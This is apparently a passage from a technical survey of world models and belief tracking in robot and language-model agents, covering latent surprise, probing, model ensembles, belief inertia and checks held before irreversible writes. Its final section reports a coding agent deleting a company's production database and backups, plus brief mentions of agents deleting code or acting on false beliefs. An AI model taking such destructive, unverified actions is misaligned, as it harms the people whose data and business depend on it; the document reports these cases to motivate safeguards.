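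Some of the model's errors still have physical units, because its actions are in metres. In one test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres, but the model rated a movement of about 5 centimetres as best. The robot can correct this error on its next step.

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a world model for software agents that doesn't predict observations at all. They argue that a tool's reply is hard to predict and easy to get by running the tool. Their model instead judges whether a proposed action is critical, exploratory or unproductive, and rewrites the unproductive ones. It improved average scores on six sets of tasks by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative. The argument is convincing for read-only actions, but a write action has already made its change by the time the agent gets the real reply. An agent also doesn't need to predict a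 whole file listing to learn from it, since predicting the number of files may be enough.

### Surprise in latent space

The divergence between prior and posterior can also serve as a check while a DreamerV3-style agent runs. It measures how much an observation changed the agent's belief, so researchers often call it *surprise*.

Suppose a robot's latent state includes a variable with four possible values. An engineer compares them with recorded images and finds that the first usually goes with a cup standing upright and the second with a cup on its side. The robot nudges the cup and expects it to stay upright, so its prior is (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10). If the cup falls over, the posterior might be (0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05). The surprise is

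$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.70} + 0.85\ln\frac{0.85}{0.10} + 2 \times 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} = 1.62 \text{ nats}.$$

Nearly all of the surprise comes from the second probability, which rose from 10 to 85 percent. If the cup stays upright and the posterior is (0.75, 0.09, 0.08, 0.08), the surprise is only 0.007 nats.

High surprise doesn't always mean the agent was wrong. Suppose the robot doesn't know how another cup is standing, so its prior is 0.25 for each value. After it looks, the posterior is (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The surprise is 1.22 nats, although the robot held no mistaken belief. A check with an alarm threshold of 1 nat would treat this much like the fallen cup. The Kalman filter's gate distinguishes these cases better, because it allows a larger innovation when the filter was uncertain.

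The engineer therefore has to set the alarm threshold from recorded runs. During training, DreamerV3 ignores divergences below 1 nat, so a well-trained model may show a divergence of about that size on an ordinary step. DreamerV3 also spreads 1 percent of each distribution evenly over all the values, so no value has a probability of zero. For a variable with four values, this limits the divergence to about 5.9 nats.

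### What the encoder leaves out

Low surprise is weak evidence that a belief is accurate. Suppose the robot is about to turn over the cup, which may contain water. If the encoder produces the same posterior for full and empty cups, the surprise is 0.007 nats either way. Everything else the agent calculates from the latent state is also the same, so no test on that state can detect the water.

Information can be lost before it reaches the encoder. PlaNet shrank its camera images to 64 by 64 pixels, which would hide a thin crack or a small puddle. Training then encourages the encoder to discard more, because the representation loss favours latent variables that are easy to predict. Discarding detail is often useful. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes RePo, a method that deliberately makes the latent state less sensitive to visual distractions while keeping what matters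 for the reward. But what matters depends on the task, so if nobody tipped a cup over during training, the model may have learned to ignore the cup's contents.

The survey calls the failure to tell two different situations apart *state aliasing*. It resembles the cart filter's failure to detect the sensor offset. An engineer can write down the cart's equations and work out which errors would go unnoticed, but a learned encoder has no such equations.

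Decoding the latent state into an image and comparing it with the camera's image can expose some omissions. This works poorly for small things like a spill, because leaving out a few pixels barely changes the average error. A more direct test is to run the encoder on pairs of situations that differ only in the important fact, such as a full cup and an empty one, and check whether the latent states differ.

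### Looking for the state inside a network

Researchers can use a more general method, called *probing*, to find out whether a network's internal numbers contain a particular fact. They record the numbers in many situations where they know the answer, then train a small classifier to recover the answer from the numbers. This kind of probing is unrelated to an agent's probes of its surroundings.

The best-known early case is Othello-GPT, from Kenneth Li and colleagues' 2022 paper "Emergent World Representations". In the board game Othello, each move can flip several of the opponent's discs, so you need the full list of moves to work out the position. The researchers trained a small transformer on such lists without telling it that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, and a classifier could recover the contents of the 64 squares from its activations with an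 error of about 2 percent, compared with about 25 percent for an untrained network.

A classifier can recover a fact from a network's internal numbers even if the network doesn't use that fact. Li and colleagues therefore changed those numbers to represent a flipped disc, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This was much stronger evidence that the network used its representation of the board than the classifier's results alone.

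This kind of test can give misleading results when the designer's variables differ from the ones the network uses. Simple linear classifiers had done badly at recovering whether a disc was black or white. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues tested instead whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear classifiers worked very well. The network had encoded the position all along, but by player rather than by colour. In 2025, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the Othello work with seven language models and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

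In "Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream" (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues tested whether a network represents uncertainty as well as facts. They generated text from a small random process with hidden states, for which they could calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe after each symbol. With three hidden states, each belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The ideal beliefs formed a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then used a linear map to find the same fractal in its activations. A network can therefore learn something close to Bayesian beliefs from next-symbol prediction alone. A 2025 follow-up by Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues traced how the transformer's layers approximate the Bayesian update.

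These successes came from small worlds with exact rules and plentiful data. In "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues instead trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always gave valid routes between two points. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that the routes implied, it contained streets that did not exist, some of which passed over other streets.

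When the researchers forced one model off its chosen route at about 1 percent of turns, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly 100 percent to about two-thirds. A test of ordinary predictions would have missed this weakness, because the model's next turn was nearly always legal without detours. A model trained on random wandering handled detours much better than those trained on efficient routes, probably because its training data covered many more combinations of streets.

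The taxi models had to track their location from the list of turns alone, while an agent like DreamerV3 receives a new image at each step and can recover from a detour. The result therefore applies most directly to imagined rollouts and to software agents that infer what is on a disk from the commands they have run.

Later work has made it harder to infer a coherent world model from good predictions. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted them very accurately. When they trained it further to estimate the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

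Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state, so it doesn't settle whether an agent keeps accurate beliefs about things it cannot see.

Tests for robots are less advanced. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends checking whether a latent state predicts the next observation, whether its uncertainty grows while an object is out of view, and whether new observations fit the earlier history. The cart's filter passes the second check automatically, but a learned model may not. An engineer could test this by hiding a moving toy behind a screen and seeing whether the model's prior spreads out over time. The survey also reports that little research directly addresses stale or corrupted memory in world models, and it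 presents its own safeguards as untested requirements.

### Disagreement between several models

Another limitation of surprise is that the agent can calculate it only after an observation, so it gives no warning about an action the agent is still imagining. To get a warning earlier, one can train several models on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point, and compare their predictions. The predictions should agree where the models had plenty of data and differ where they had little.

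For example, suppose five models predict how far a cup will slide when the robot pushes it. Each gives a best guess and a standard deviation.

| Surface | Five best guesses | Standard deviation each model states | Combined standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar table | 20, 21, 19, 20, 20 cm | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| Bumpy table, seen often | 20, 21, 19, 20, 20 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Newly waxed table, never seen | 12, 31, 20, 44, 23 cm | 3 cm | 11 cm |

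The combined variance is the average of the models' predicted variances plus the variance of their mean predictions. On the waxed table, every model predicts a low variance, and only the disagreement between their mean predictions shows that none of them can reliably predict what will happen.

The bumpy and waxed tables have similar combined uncertainty but need different responses. The models have already learned the bumpy table well, and more training would not make the cup's path predictable, so the robot should look again after the push. On the waxed table, the robot could learn a lot from a few gentle test pushes. A single recurrent state-space model mainly captures the kind of uncertainty found on the bumpy table. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) explains that training makes the spread of the prior reflect the unobservable disturbances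 in the recordings.

Agents have used disagreement among their models in opposite ways. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) seeks out situations where its models disagree, because it has the most to learn there. MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020) learns from a fixed dataset and ends an imagined rollout with a penalty when its models disagree too much. An agent about to do something irreversible should treat disagreement as a reason to avoid the action, as MOReL does, or gather more sensor evidence first.

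Agreement among the models proves little if they all miss the same information. They learn from the same data and often use the same encoder, so if the encoder leaves out the water in a cup, all five will confidently predict that turning the cup over is harmless.

Running several large models also takes more computing power. *MEND* (2026) uses less by calculating a signal from a single predicted latent state. It uses this signal both to check whether the prediction is implausible as a latent state and to correct it. This can catch a rollout whose predictions have become implausible. It is less suited to catching plausible mistakes, such as predicting an upright cup when the real cup has fallen over. The correction also adds no new evidence about the world, so the agent still has to check the prediction against sensor data.

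### Choosing between learned and explicit states

| | Explicit state estimate | Learned latent state |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the variables | A designer | Training, guided by the data and the loss |
| What the uncertainty means | The error to expect if the designer's noise figures are right | Usually the spread of outcomes in similar training situations; some models give none |
| Whether an error has physical units | Yes | Only after someone decodes the state or trains a classifier |
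| Outside familiar conditions | The formulas keep working, but their assumptions may be false | The prediction may be wrong and confident, with no list of assumptions to inspect |
| What it can represent | Only the listed variables | Anything in the observations that helped reduce the loss |

The last row shows the main reason to use a learned model. To make the cart's filter account for a person on the track, an engineer would have to write a new motion model and a new sensor model. A world model can learn about people, towels and shadows from the same recordings. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, including simulated walking and video games, with the same settings. An engineer using explicit states would have needed a different list of variables for almost every task.

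Learned models can also use unlabelled recordings. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video. When they included the player's actions for only 100 of those hours, the model gained 85 percent of the benefit of having all the actions, as judged by one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit by another. In a separate experiment that included the actions for all the videos, Dreamer 4 became the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game by learning purely from recordings, although it succeeded in only 0.7 percent of attempts.

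Both kinds of state can fail in unfamiliar conditions. When the cart's wheel wore down, its filter became overconfident, but a technician could trace this to one false assumption, that the wheels never slip. With a learned model, the cause may be spread over millions of numbers. Assran and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 was sensitive to the camera's position. The model has to infer from the image which direction is forward, which is often impossible when the robot's base is out of view. They tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

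Several recent systems use both kinds of state. V-JEPA 2 receives the arm's position, orientation and grip as seven numbers alongside its learned features. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a robot whose model has named parameters. Before fitting these parameters to recordings, the agent must declare an expected value and limits for each. It must not use the result of one fit as the starting belief for another fit to the same recordings, because that would count the evidence twice.

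An explicit belief also makes it easy to record that the agent hasn't looked. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a language-model agent a separate belief about the location of each object in its task. At first, all the probability is on "unseen". Once the agent has seen enough walls to know where it is in the room, the probability spreads evenly over the squares where the object could be, and the first sighting moves it all to one square. The agent is then completely certain, which suits a small game where objects stay put, but in a busy kitchen its beliefs would soon be out of date.

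In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot keeps two lists of objects with their types and coordinates. One records what the robot believes, and the other records what it thinks a person believes, based on what that person could have seen. Both lists use the same named variables, so the robot can compare them object by object.

The most useful division for checking is to let the learned model handle the images and keep explicit variables for the few facts that a risky action depends on. A robot about to turn a cup over can have a variable for whether the cup is empty, which starts as "unknown", and a rule that the arm may not turn the cup until a sensor reading has replaced that value. The learned model can still plan the movement. If the model's encoder can't detect water, weighing the cup may show whether it is empty.

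## Why language agents keep beliefs their observations contradict

A typical language-model agent's only record of its situation is a transcript of the user's task, its actions and the environment's replies, which the model reads before each new action. The agent has no named variable for a fact such as whether a cup is empty. Many agents use ReAct, a 2022 prompting method in which the model also writes a short thought before it acts. The thought may state some of the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't have to cover the facts that the next action depends on. The other beliefs are implicit, consisting of whatever the model infers from the transcript at that moment.

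An implicit belief can depend on how the evidence is presented as well as on the evidence itself. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) points out that two transcripts can justify the same probabilities and still lead a model to different actions because their text differs in order or format. An implicit belief also has no separate correction step. The cart's filter recalculates its estimate whenever a reading passes the gate, but a language agent's belief changes only if the model takes the new text into account.

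### Overlooking the knife

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore by reading descriptions and typing commands. In one example, an agent has to put a clean knife on the countertop. It goes to a table and receives a list of objects that includes a knife, but then writes that it still needs to find a knife and goes to search a drawer.

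They call this *observational neglect* and counted the runs in which it occurred:

| Agent | Successful runs with neglect | Failed runs with neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no extra training | 10% | 20% |
| Trained on examples of good runs | 7% | 77% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 7% | 70% |

Neglect was therefore common in the trained agents' failures but absent from four in five of the prompted agent's failures. These counts don't show that neglect caused the failures, because failed runs probably last longer than successful ones and so give the agent more chances to overlook something.

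### Asking the model what it believes

To measure an implicit belief, Wang and colleagues add a yes-or-no question to the transcript, such as whether the key is in the box. They then read the model's *logits* for "yes" and "no", which are the scores it gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. A model may favour one answer whatever the transcript contains, so they subtract the result of asking the same question with an empty transcript:

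$$\beta = (\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{with transcript}} - (\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{empty transcript}}$$

They reverse the sign of $\beta$ when the true answer is "no", so that a positive value means a correct belief and a negative value an incorrect one.

With this correction, the probe measures how far the transcript shifts the model's scores toward "yes" or "no", rather than which answer scores higher. Suppose there is a knife on the table, and the model's "yes" score is 0.4 below its "no" score with an empty transcript, but only 0.1 below with the full one. The corrected value is +0.3, which counts as a correct belief even though the model would still answer "no".

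Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases of neglect from the trained agents and probed the relevant belief at three points. Before the action that led to the overlooked observation, the probe's value was close to zero, so the agent had no firm belief either way. After the action but before the observation, the value became clearly negative. After the observation, it rose slightly but stayed negative. The researchers call this failure to update *belief inertia*. In Kalman filter terms, the agent made a wrong prediction and then corrected it with a gain close to zero.

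The last of these measurements is less informative than it looks. Wang and colleagues chose the cases because the agent's next thought ignored the observation. In their reliability test, the probe agreed with the next thought 96 percent of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92 percent when it implied "yes". A probe that agrees with the next thought so often would almost have to give a wrong answer in these cases. The middle measurement is more informative because it suggests that the agent forms the mistaken belief when it acts, before it has any reply to misread.

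The paper describes this mistaken belief as strong, but the plotted values go no lower than about −0.4. If these values are plain differences between logits, as the formula implies, then even at the lowest value a model that was otherwise evenly split would still give the correct answer a probability of about 40 percent.

Wang and colleagues cut the transcript to the last two turns to test whether its length explained the neglect, since models sometimes miss details buried in a lot of text. The shorter transcript still contained the overlooked observation and made it easy to find, but belief inertia persisted in 95 percent of the cases.

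### Adding the true state

Wang and colleagues next added a description of the true state of the household to the transcript. The probed belief became correct, and both trained agents completed markedly more of the tasks. They conclude that these agents could reason well enough to succeed and that the main obstacle was their failure to update their beliefs.

The result supports this, but a description of the true state may also include facts the agent had not yet observed, such as the location of another object it needs. A stricter test would add only the observation the agent had overlooked.

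The test also does not show whether the probed belief drives the agent's actions. The added text changed both the answer to the probe and the next action, but it could have affected each one separately. The Othello-GPT experiment gave stronger evidence of a causal link because the researchers changed the network's internal representation directly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) is about this possible difference between what an agent believes and what it does.

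### Estimate, verify, update

Wang and colleagues' remedy, called EVU, requires the model to write its belief down and revise it at every step:

1. The model estimates what its last action should have revealed.
2. It verifies the estimate by comparing it with the actual observation.
3. It updates a short written belief, which covers where it is, what it is holding and what it knows about the objects in its task.
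4. It uses the updated belief to choose its next action.

This resembles the cycle of prediction, observation and correction in a filter, and Wang and colleagues credit the method's success to the prediction. They argue that an agent that only reflects on its past may keep its old belief, but recording what it expects lets it detect when an observation is surprising.

However, their formula for the estimate already includes the new observation:

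$$E_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid B_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $E_t$ is the estimate, $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, $B_{t-1}$ is the previous belief, $a_{t-1}$ is the last action and $o_t$ is the reply to it. The prompt also supplies the reply before the model states what it expected to see, what it actually saw and whether the two agree. The model can therefore adjust its stated expectation to fit the reply, which the cart's filter cannot do because it calculates its prediction before the reading arrives.

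The probe results fit this concern. After the agents acted but before they received the reply, their beliefs moved away from the truth. Their beliefs moved towards the truth when they wrote an EVU estimate, as one would expect if the estimate used the reply.

The improvement in task success may still be real, but it doesn't show that predicting first was the cause. Comparing the old belief with the new observation in writing may be enough to produce the improvement. To test the original claim, a designer could have the agent write its expectation along with the action and store the expectation before running the action, which would remove $o_t$ from the formula.

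### Results for strong and weak models

Wang and colleagues tested EVU in three text environments, ALFWorld, VirtualHome (simulated household chores) and ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments). These are the success rates without and with EVU on tasks the agents had not seen in training. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
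|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct prompting | 47.6 → 49.8% | 12.8 → 13.6% | 57.8 → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on examples | 50.7 → 56.7% | 20.0 → 34.4% | 13.7 → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 70.8 → 79.1% | 24.8 → 36.0% | 52.8 → 70.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 44.0 → 49.3% | 19.4 → 36.9% | 42.9 → 50.3% |

DeepSeek V3.2 is by far the largest of these models, and it gained the least. With EVU, it completed about three more tasks out of 134 in ALFWorld and one more out of 125 in VirtualHome. The small Qwen models gained much more, but Wang and colleagues trained them to use EVU and only prompted DeepSeek to use it. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether EVU helps strong models less or whether prompting works less well than training.

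The gains don't seem to come from writing more alone. When DeepSeek had to reflect several times before acting, it wrote slightly more reasoning text than with EVU but completed only 46.3 percent of the ALFWorld tasks, fewer than with plain ReAct.

A shorter transcript may explain a good part of the benefit, though. Wang and colleagues also tested MEM1, which compresses the history into a summary without the estimate and verification steps. It completed 64.9 percent of the unseen ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 70.8 percent for EVU. Qwen2.5-3B scored 52.8 percent with GRPO alone, so if MEM1 used the same model, compression by itself achieved about two-thirds of EVU's gain.

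### A belief as a text summary

A written summary is the simplest way to make an agent's beliefs explicit. *ABBEL* (2025) describes a strict version in which the agent chooses each action using only its instructions and a note of its beliefs. At the start, the note records that the agent has no beliefs yet. After each action, the agent rewrites the note using the previous version, the action and the reply it received. The designer needs only two prompts, one for acting and one for updating the note.

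However, a mistake in the note can become permanent. An agent that overlooks a knife can still notice it later in a full transcript, but if the agent keeps only a note and leaves the knife out, it has no record of it.

*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by keeping some of the original evidence. Its agent writes down its progress on the task, lists the actions it has already tried at the current stage, and decides which observations to save word for word. Across eight environments, the agent completed 81.0 percent of tasks and needed 9.5 steps on average instead of 13.0. Training the agent required records of successful runs. A language model labelled the progress made at each step, and people then checked the labels.

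They note that this belief is not a probability estimate. A summary can include a word like "probably", but nothing in the method requires the model to include such words or use them accurately.

### Claims with stated confidence

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into two language models. The belief model receives the goal, the previous belief and the new observation, and writes a list of claims, each labeled confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The second model chooses the action from the goal, this list and the latest observation, without the full history.

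The prompt reserves "confirmed" for facts the agent observed on the current turn and uses "almost certain" for facts it observed earlier. This partly addresses stale beliefs, which BKLVA, the planner with an "unknown" value, doesn't account for. However, the label doesn't drop further with time, so a sighting from fifty steps ago gets the same label as one from two steps ago.

Singh and colleagues train both models together, and part of the belief model's reward directly penalises belief inertia:

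$$r = \frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{new}} + N_{\text{missing}}} \times \left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{stale}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of new facts that the model adds correctly. The second is the share of the model's claims that it leaves unchanged even though the observation contradicts them. If an observation contains four new facts, and the model adds three correctly but leaves two of its ten claims out of date, the reward is $0.75 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.6$.

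Agent-BRACE was trained on one kind of text adventure and tested on that kind and two others. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, it succeeded in 79.3 percent of games on average, compared with 74.0 percent for the same model trained to act directly from the full transcript. With Qwen2.5-3B the gap was larger, at 72.8 to 58.3 percent. In cooking games, however, Qwen3-4B did better without Agent-BRACE, winning 75.5 percent rather than 69.0 percent.

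The degrees of confidence also seem to help. When the belief model could use only "confirmed" and "unknown", average success fell to 65.3 percent with Qwen3-4B and 68.3 percent with Qwen2.5-3B. Replacing the claims with a plain summary lowered success much further, to 45.3 and 39.4 percent, but this comparison is less fair because the summarising model received no joint training. Keeping the labelled claims but freezing the belief model gave 56.7 and 51.3 percent, so training accounts for much of the difference.

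The labels are still poor as probabilities. Singh and colleagues measured them with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. An agent that gave every claim a probability of 50 percent would do better, with a score of 0.25, although Singh and colleagues describe their result as better than chance. Some of the error probably comes from the scoring rule, which treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, even though more than half of the claims labelled "unknown" were true.

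Claims labelled "confirmed", the top of the scale, were more reliable. The language model used to judge the claims rated at least 95 percent of them as true. That would be good enough for choosing which room to search, but not for the action in the earlier example, where failure carries a penalty of 200 units and a check was worthwhile once the chance of error exceeded about 0.8 percent.

The designer has to choose in advance what the belief covers. For these games, that meant the agent's location, the exits, the relevant objects, the inventory and progress towards each goal. The training reward also requires the true state of the environment, which a simulator can supply but a user's computer or a kitchen usually can't. When Singh and colleagues removed the game-specific prompt and the initial training examples, average success with Qwen3-4B fell to 69.3 percent, below that of the agent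 that used the full transcript.

### A Bayes filter outside the model

The Belief-State Engine uses an ordinary program, instead of the language model, to update beliefs. The program runs a Bayes filter with the same two steps as the cart's. It gives the language model a table of possible states and their probabilities, along with a fixed description of the task, and the model chooses an action. The model never receives the transcript, so it cannot overlook an observation or react to how an earlier one was worded.

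Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that an agent built this way acts only on its belief. The action can still be a bad one, because the language model may choose poorly from the table. The proof assumes that the filter has a correct description of the world.

In tests with GPT-4o on the two-door tiger problem, the agent with the filter chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games, after listening 1.45 times on average. It chose the safe door in 32 games when it had only the latest observation, and also in 32 when it kept its own belief in words. In both of these versions, it opened a door straight away every time.

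This is a promising result from a small test. The uncertainty ranges for the average reward overlap, and when Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the filter version again for a separate comparison, it succeeded in only 21 of 25 games. On a second task, a simulated attack on six networked machines, the version with a written belief had the highest average reward, but the differences were too small to separate the methods. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only three of the six planned alternatives (two, not counting the method itself) and never tested the planned second language model, although the abstract claims improvements on both tasks, against all six alternatives and with the second model.

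A variation without the filter's correction step illustrates complete belief inertia. The probabilities stayed at 50:50 no matter what the agent heard, and in 23 of 25 games it was still listening when time ran out.

The filter needs much more advance knowledge than the other methods because someone has to write out all the POMDP's states and probabilities. For Gupta's folder, a designer could list three states (on the desktop, somewhere else or missing) and estimate how often mkdir would finish without an error in each. That is manageable for one fact, but the six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, already give 64 combinations, and twenty such facts would give more than a million.

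If an observation has zero probability in every state the filter considers possible, the program records the event for a person to review. This warns that the designer's list is wrong or incomplete, while a written summary provides no such warning.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* also uses hand-specified states and update rules. It presents them as a way to test whether access to an explicit belief helps a language model, not as a practical design for larger environments.

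### When the observation is wrong

In ALFWorld and the text adventures, the environment's replies are accurate, so an agent can safely replace any belief that a reply contradicts. Agent-BRACE's prompt instructs the belief model to do this immediately. A coding agent that did the same would give up a correct belief if its search tool wrongly reported that a function doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or ambiguous feedback could make EVU's updates unstable. Only the Belief-State Engine is designed to allow for misleading observations, and it can do so because it is given in advance how often each observation is wrong.

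These agents also receive their observations as text, so they don't have to recognise a knife in a camera image. An agent that uses images could fail to record the knife because it never recognised it, and a probe of its belief would give the same wrong answer as in a case of belief inertia. The two failures need different remedies, because comparing the old belief with the observation doesn't help if the agent didn't recognise the knife in the first place.

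Most of the evidence also comes from GPT-4o or from models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3.2 is the main exception, and its gains were small, so there is little reason to assume that EVU would greatly improve the strongest current agents.

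## Checking before a software agent makes an irreversible change

Overlooking a knife in ALFWorld wastes a few of an agent's moves, but a similar mistake can do lasting damage when the agent has access to a company's live systems. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. Customers lost reservations, and some had no record of the people arriving to collect cars.

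Whether a deletion is safe depends on everything it will remove. This one would have been harmless if the data had been disposable, and reversible if a backup had survived, but according to Crane, neither was true. Cursor acted on a false belief about what it could safely delete, much as Gemini CLI acted on the belief that a folder existed.

Before an agent deletes a storage resource, it can often look up what the resource holds, which application uses it, and where the backups are. It may also learn from the provider's documentation whether deleting the resource deletes its backups.

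The infrastructure made the mistake much worse because a single call could delete both the data and its backups. Crane blamed the industry, not one agent or interface, for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards.

The quotation in the article's title comes from an explanation the agent generated after the deletion. Like Claude's account of why it deleted finished code, that explanation isn't evidence of the cause. A log of what the agent had read before the call would be much better evidence.

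### Holding a write until the evidence is in

A program that runs an agent's commands can make it check first. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the available actions into reads and writes.
2. Run the reads as usual, but hold each write that the agent proposes.
3. Gather the evidence that the write depends on, from the transcript or through new probes.
4. Release the write if the evidence supports it. Otherwise, block it and give the agent the evidence.
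5. After a write has run, read back the result.

Commands are easy to sort when the software already labels them. Web requests, for example, carry a method such as GET, which retrieves information, or DELETE, which removes something. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels where they exist. Otherwise, a language model classifies each command once from its description, and the program reuses the result for every later task.

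Labelling a write as a read is a serious mistake because the write then runs without a check. Terminal commands are particularly hard to sort because they have no read or write label, and one extra symbol can turn a command that prints a file into one that overwrites another.

Writes also differ in how easily someone can undo them. Choosing a shirt size in an online shop is a write, but the buyer can change it until the purchase goes through. A designer who lacks the resources to check every write thoroughly can save the most demanding checks for purchases, deletions and messages, where the loss from a mistake is more likely to justify the effort.

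### Missing evidence and overlooked evidence

Jiang and colleagues first studied why agents make bad writes. They used ALFWorld and AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday applications, including email and shopping, with an invented user's data. They took 30 failed runs from each, all by GPT-5-mini (a small OpenAI model) using ReAct, and classified the runs by whether the agent already had the information it needed.

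| Cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had never obtained the information | 11 | 8 |
| The agent had the information but overlooked it | 10 | 20 |
| Something else | 9 | 2 |

A user asked an agent to delete a payment card from every application. The agent deleted it from one and assumed that no other application stored a card. It was missing information and needed another probe to get it. An agent that has overlooked a fact doesn't need another probe, because the fact is already in its transcript, sometimes many steps back or in the middle of a long reply.

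The ALFWorld count of 20 is probably too high. A script assigned the causes for those runs, and it counted a run as overlooked whenever the agent had seen the objects it needed but failed later. It would count an agent that picked up the right knife, cleaned it and then ran out of moves. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the AppWorld runs by reading them, which allows finer distinctions but relies on that model's judgement.

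### ACCORD's check before each write

ACCORD addresses both causes. When the main agent proposes a write in AppWorld, a second language-model agent receives the proposal, the user's request and the transcript. It looks for relevant facts in the transcript and can run read-only commands to find others. It then approves or rejects the write. If it rejects the write, the program removes the proposal from the main agent's history and adds the evidence, and the main agent tries again.

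Suppose a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. Without a check, the agent orders everything in the cart. If it lists the cart's contents first, it can remove the extra items before ordering.

The second agent should pass on only evidence, not its own opinion, so that the main agent doesn't replace one untested belief with another. ACCORD also instructs the main agent, in its prompt, to explore the applications before it starts and to inspect their contents instead of guessing.

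Jiang and colleagues tested the parts separately with GPT-5-mini. AppWorld counts a task as completed only if it passes all of its automatic tests.

| Method | Normal tasks completed | Hard tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| ReAct with self-critique before each write | 60.1% | 40.1% |
| ReAct told to survey the applications first | 61.9% | Not reported |
| ReAct told to inspect contents instead of guessing | 69.6% | 54.2% |
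| ReAct with both instructions | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| ACCORD (both instructions and the second agent) | 78.0% | 62.6% |

Self-critique lowered the scores because it added no evidence. Jiang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the model often made a wrong assumption about the applications, then confidently rejected an action because of it. Self-critique lowered success more in ALFWorld, from 70.6 to 62.4 percent.

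A survey at the start gives the agent evidence before it knows which writes it will propose. By the time it proposes one, the relevant fact may be far back in the transcript, or the survey may have missed it. But the drop from 63.7 to 61.9 percent is only about three tasks and could be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that the survey didn't help on its own.

The table also shows that the two instructions produced most of the improvement on hard tasks. They raised the score by 18.4 points, while the second agent added 2.2 points, or about nine of the 417 tasks. Jiang and colleagues describe the second agent as the main part of ACCORD and the instructions as support, but their figures for hard tasks suggest the reverse. The second agent mattered more on normal tasks, where it added 6 points of the 14.3-point improvement.

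ACCORD helped stronger models too. On hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 73.4 to 84.2 percent, and Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download, rose from 63.1 to 69.8 percent.

### Looking for evidence against the action

An action can pass a check that gathers real evidence and still be a mistake. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AppWorld. A user has an alarm for every work meeting and asks the agent to disable the alarms for meetings that coworkers have cancelled by email. The agent searches for "cancel meeting", finds two emails, and proposes to delete the first alarm.

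ACCORD's second agent caught one mistake here. It read the documentation, found that the phone could disable an alarm without deleting it, and rejected the deletion. The main agent then disabled both alarms and proposed to finish. To check for other cancellations, the second agent searched the inbox for "cancel", found the same two meetings and approved. It missed a third coworker, whose email was titled "Skip this time?" and read "Cannot make it."

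The second search relied on the same mistaken assumption as the first, that a cancellation would contain the word "cancel". Similarly, a check for Gupta's folder could have reused the wrong relative path.

Oh and colleagues' method, BlackSwan, instead tries to find evidence that the action is wrong. Its name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's example that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while one black swan disproves it. BlackSwan holds each write and takes the model through three stages:

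1. **Expect.** The model states what the write should accomplish.
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways in which that statement could turn out to be false.
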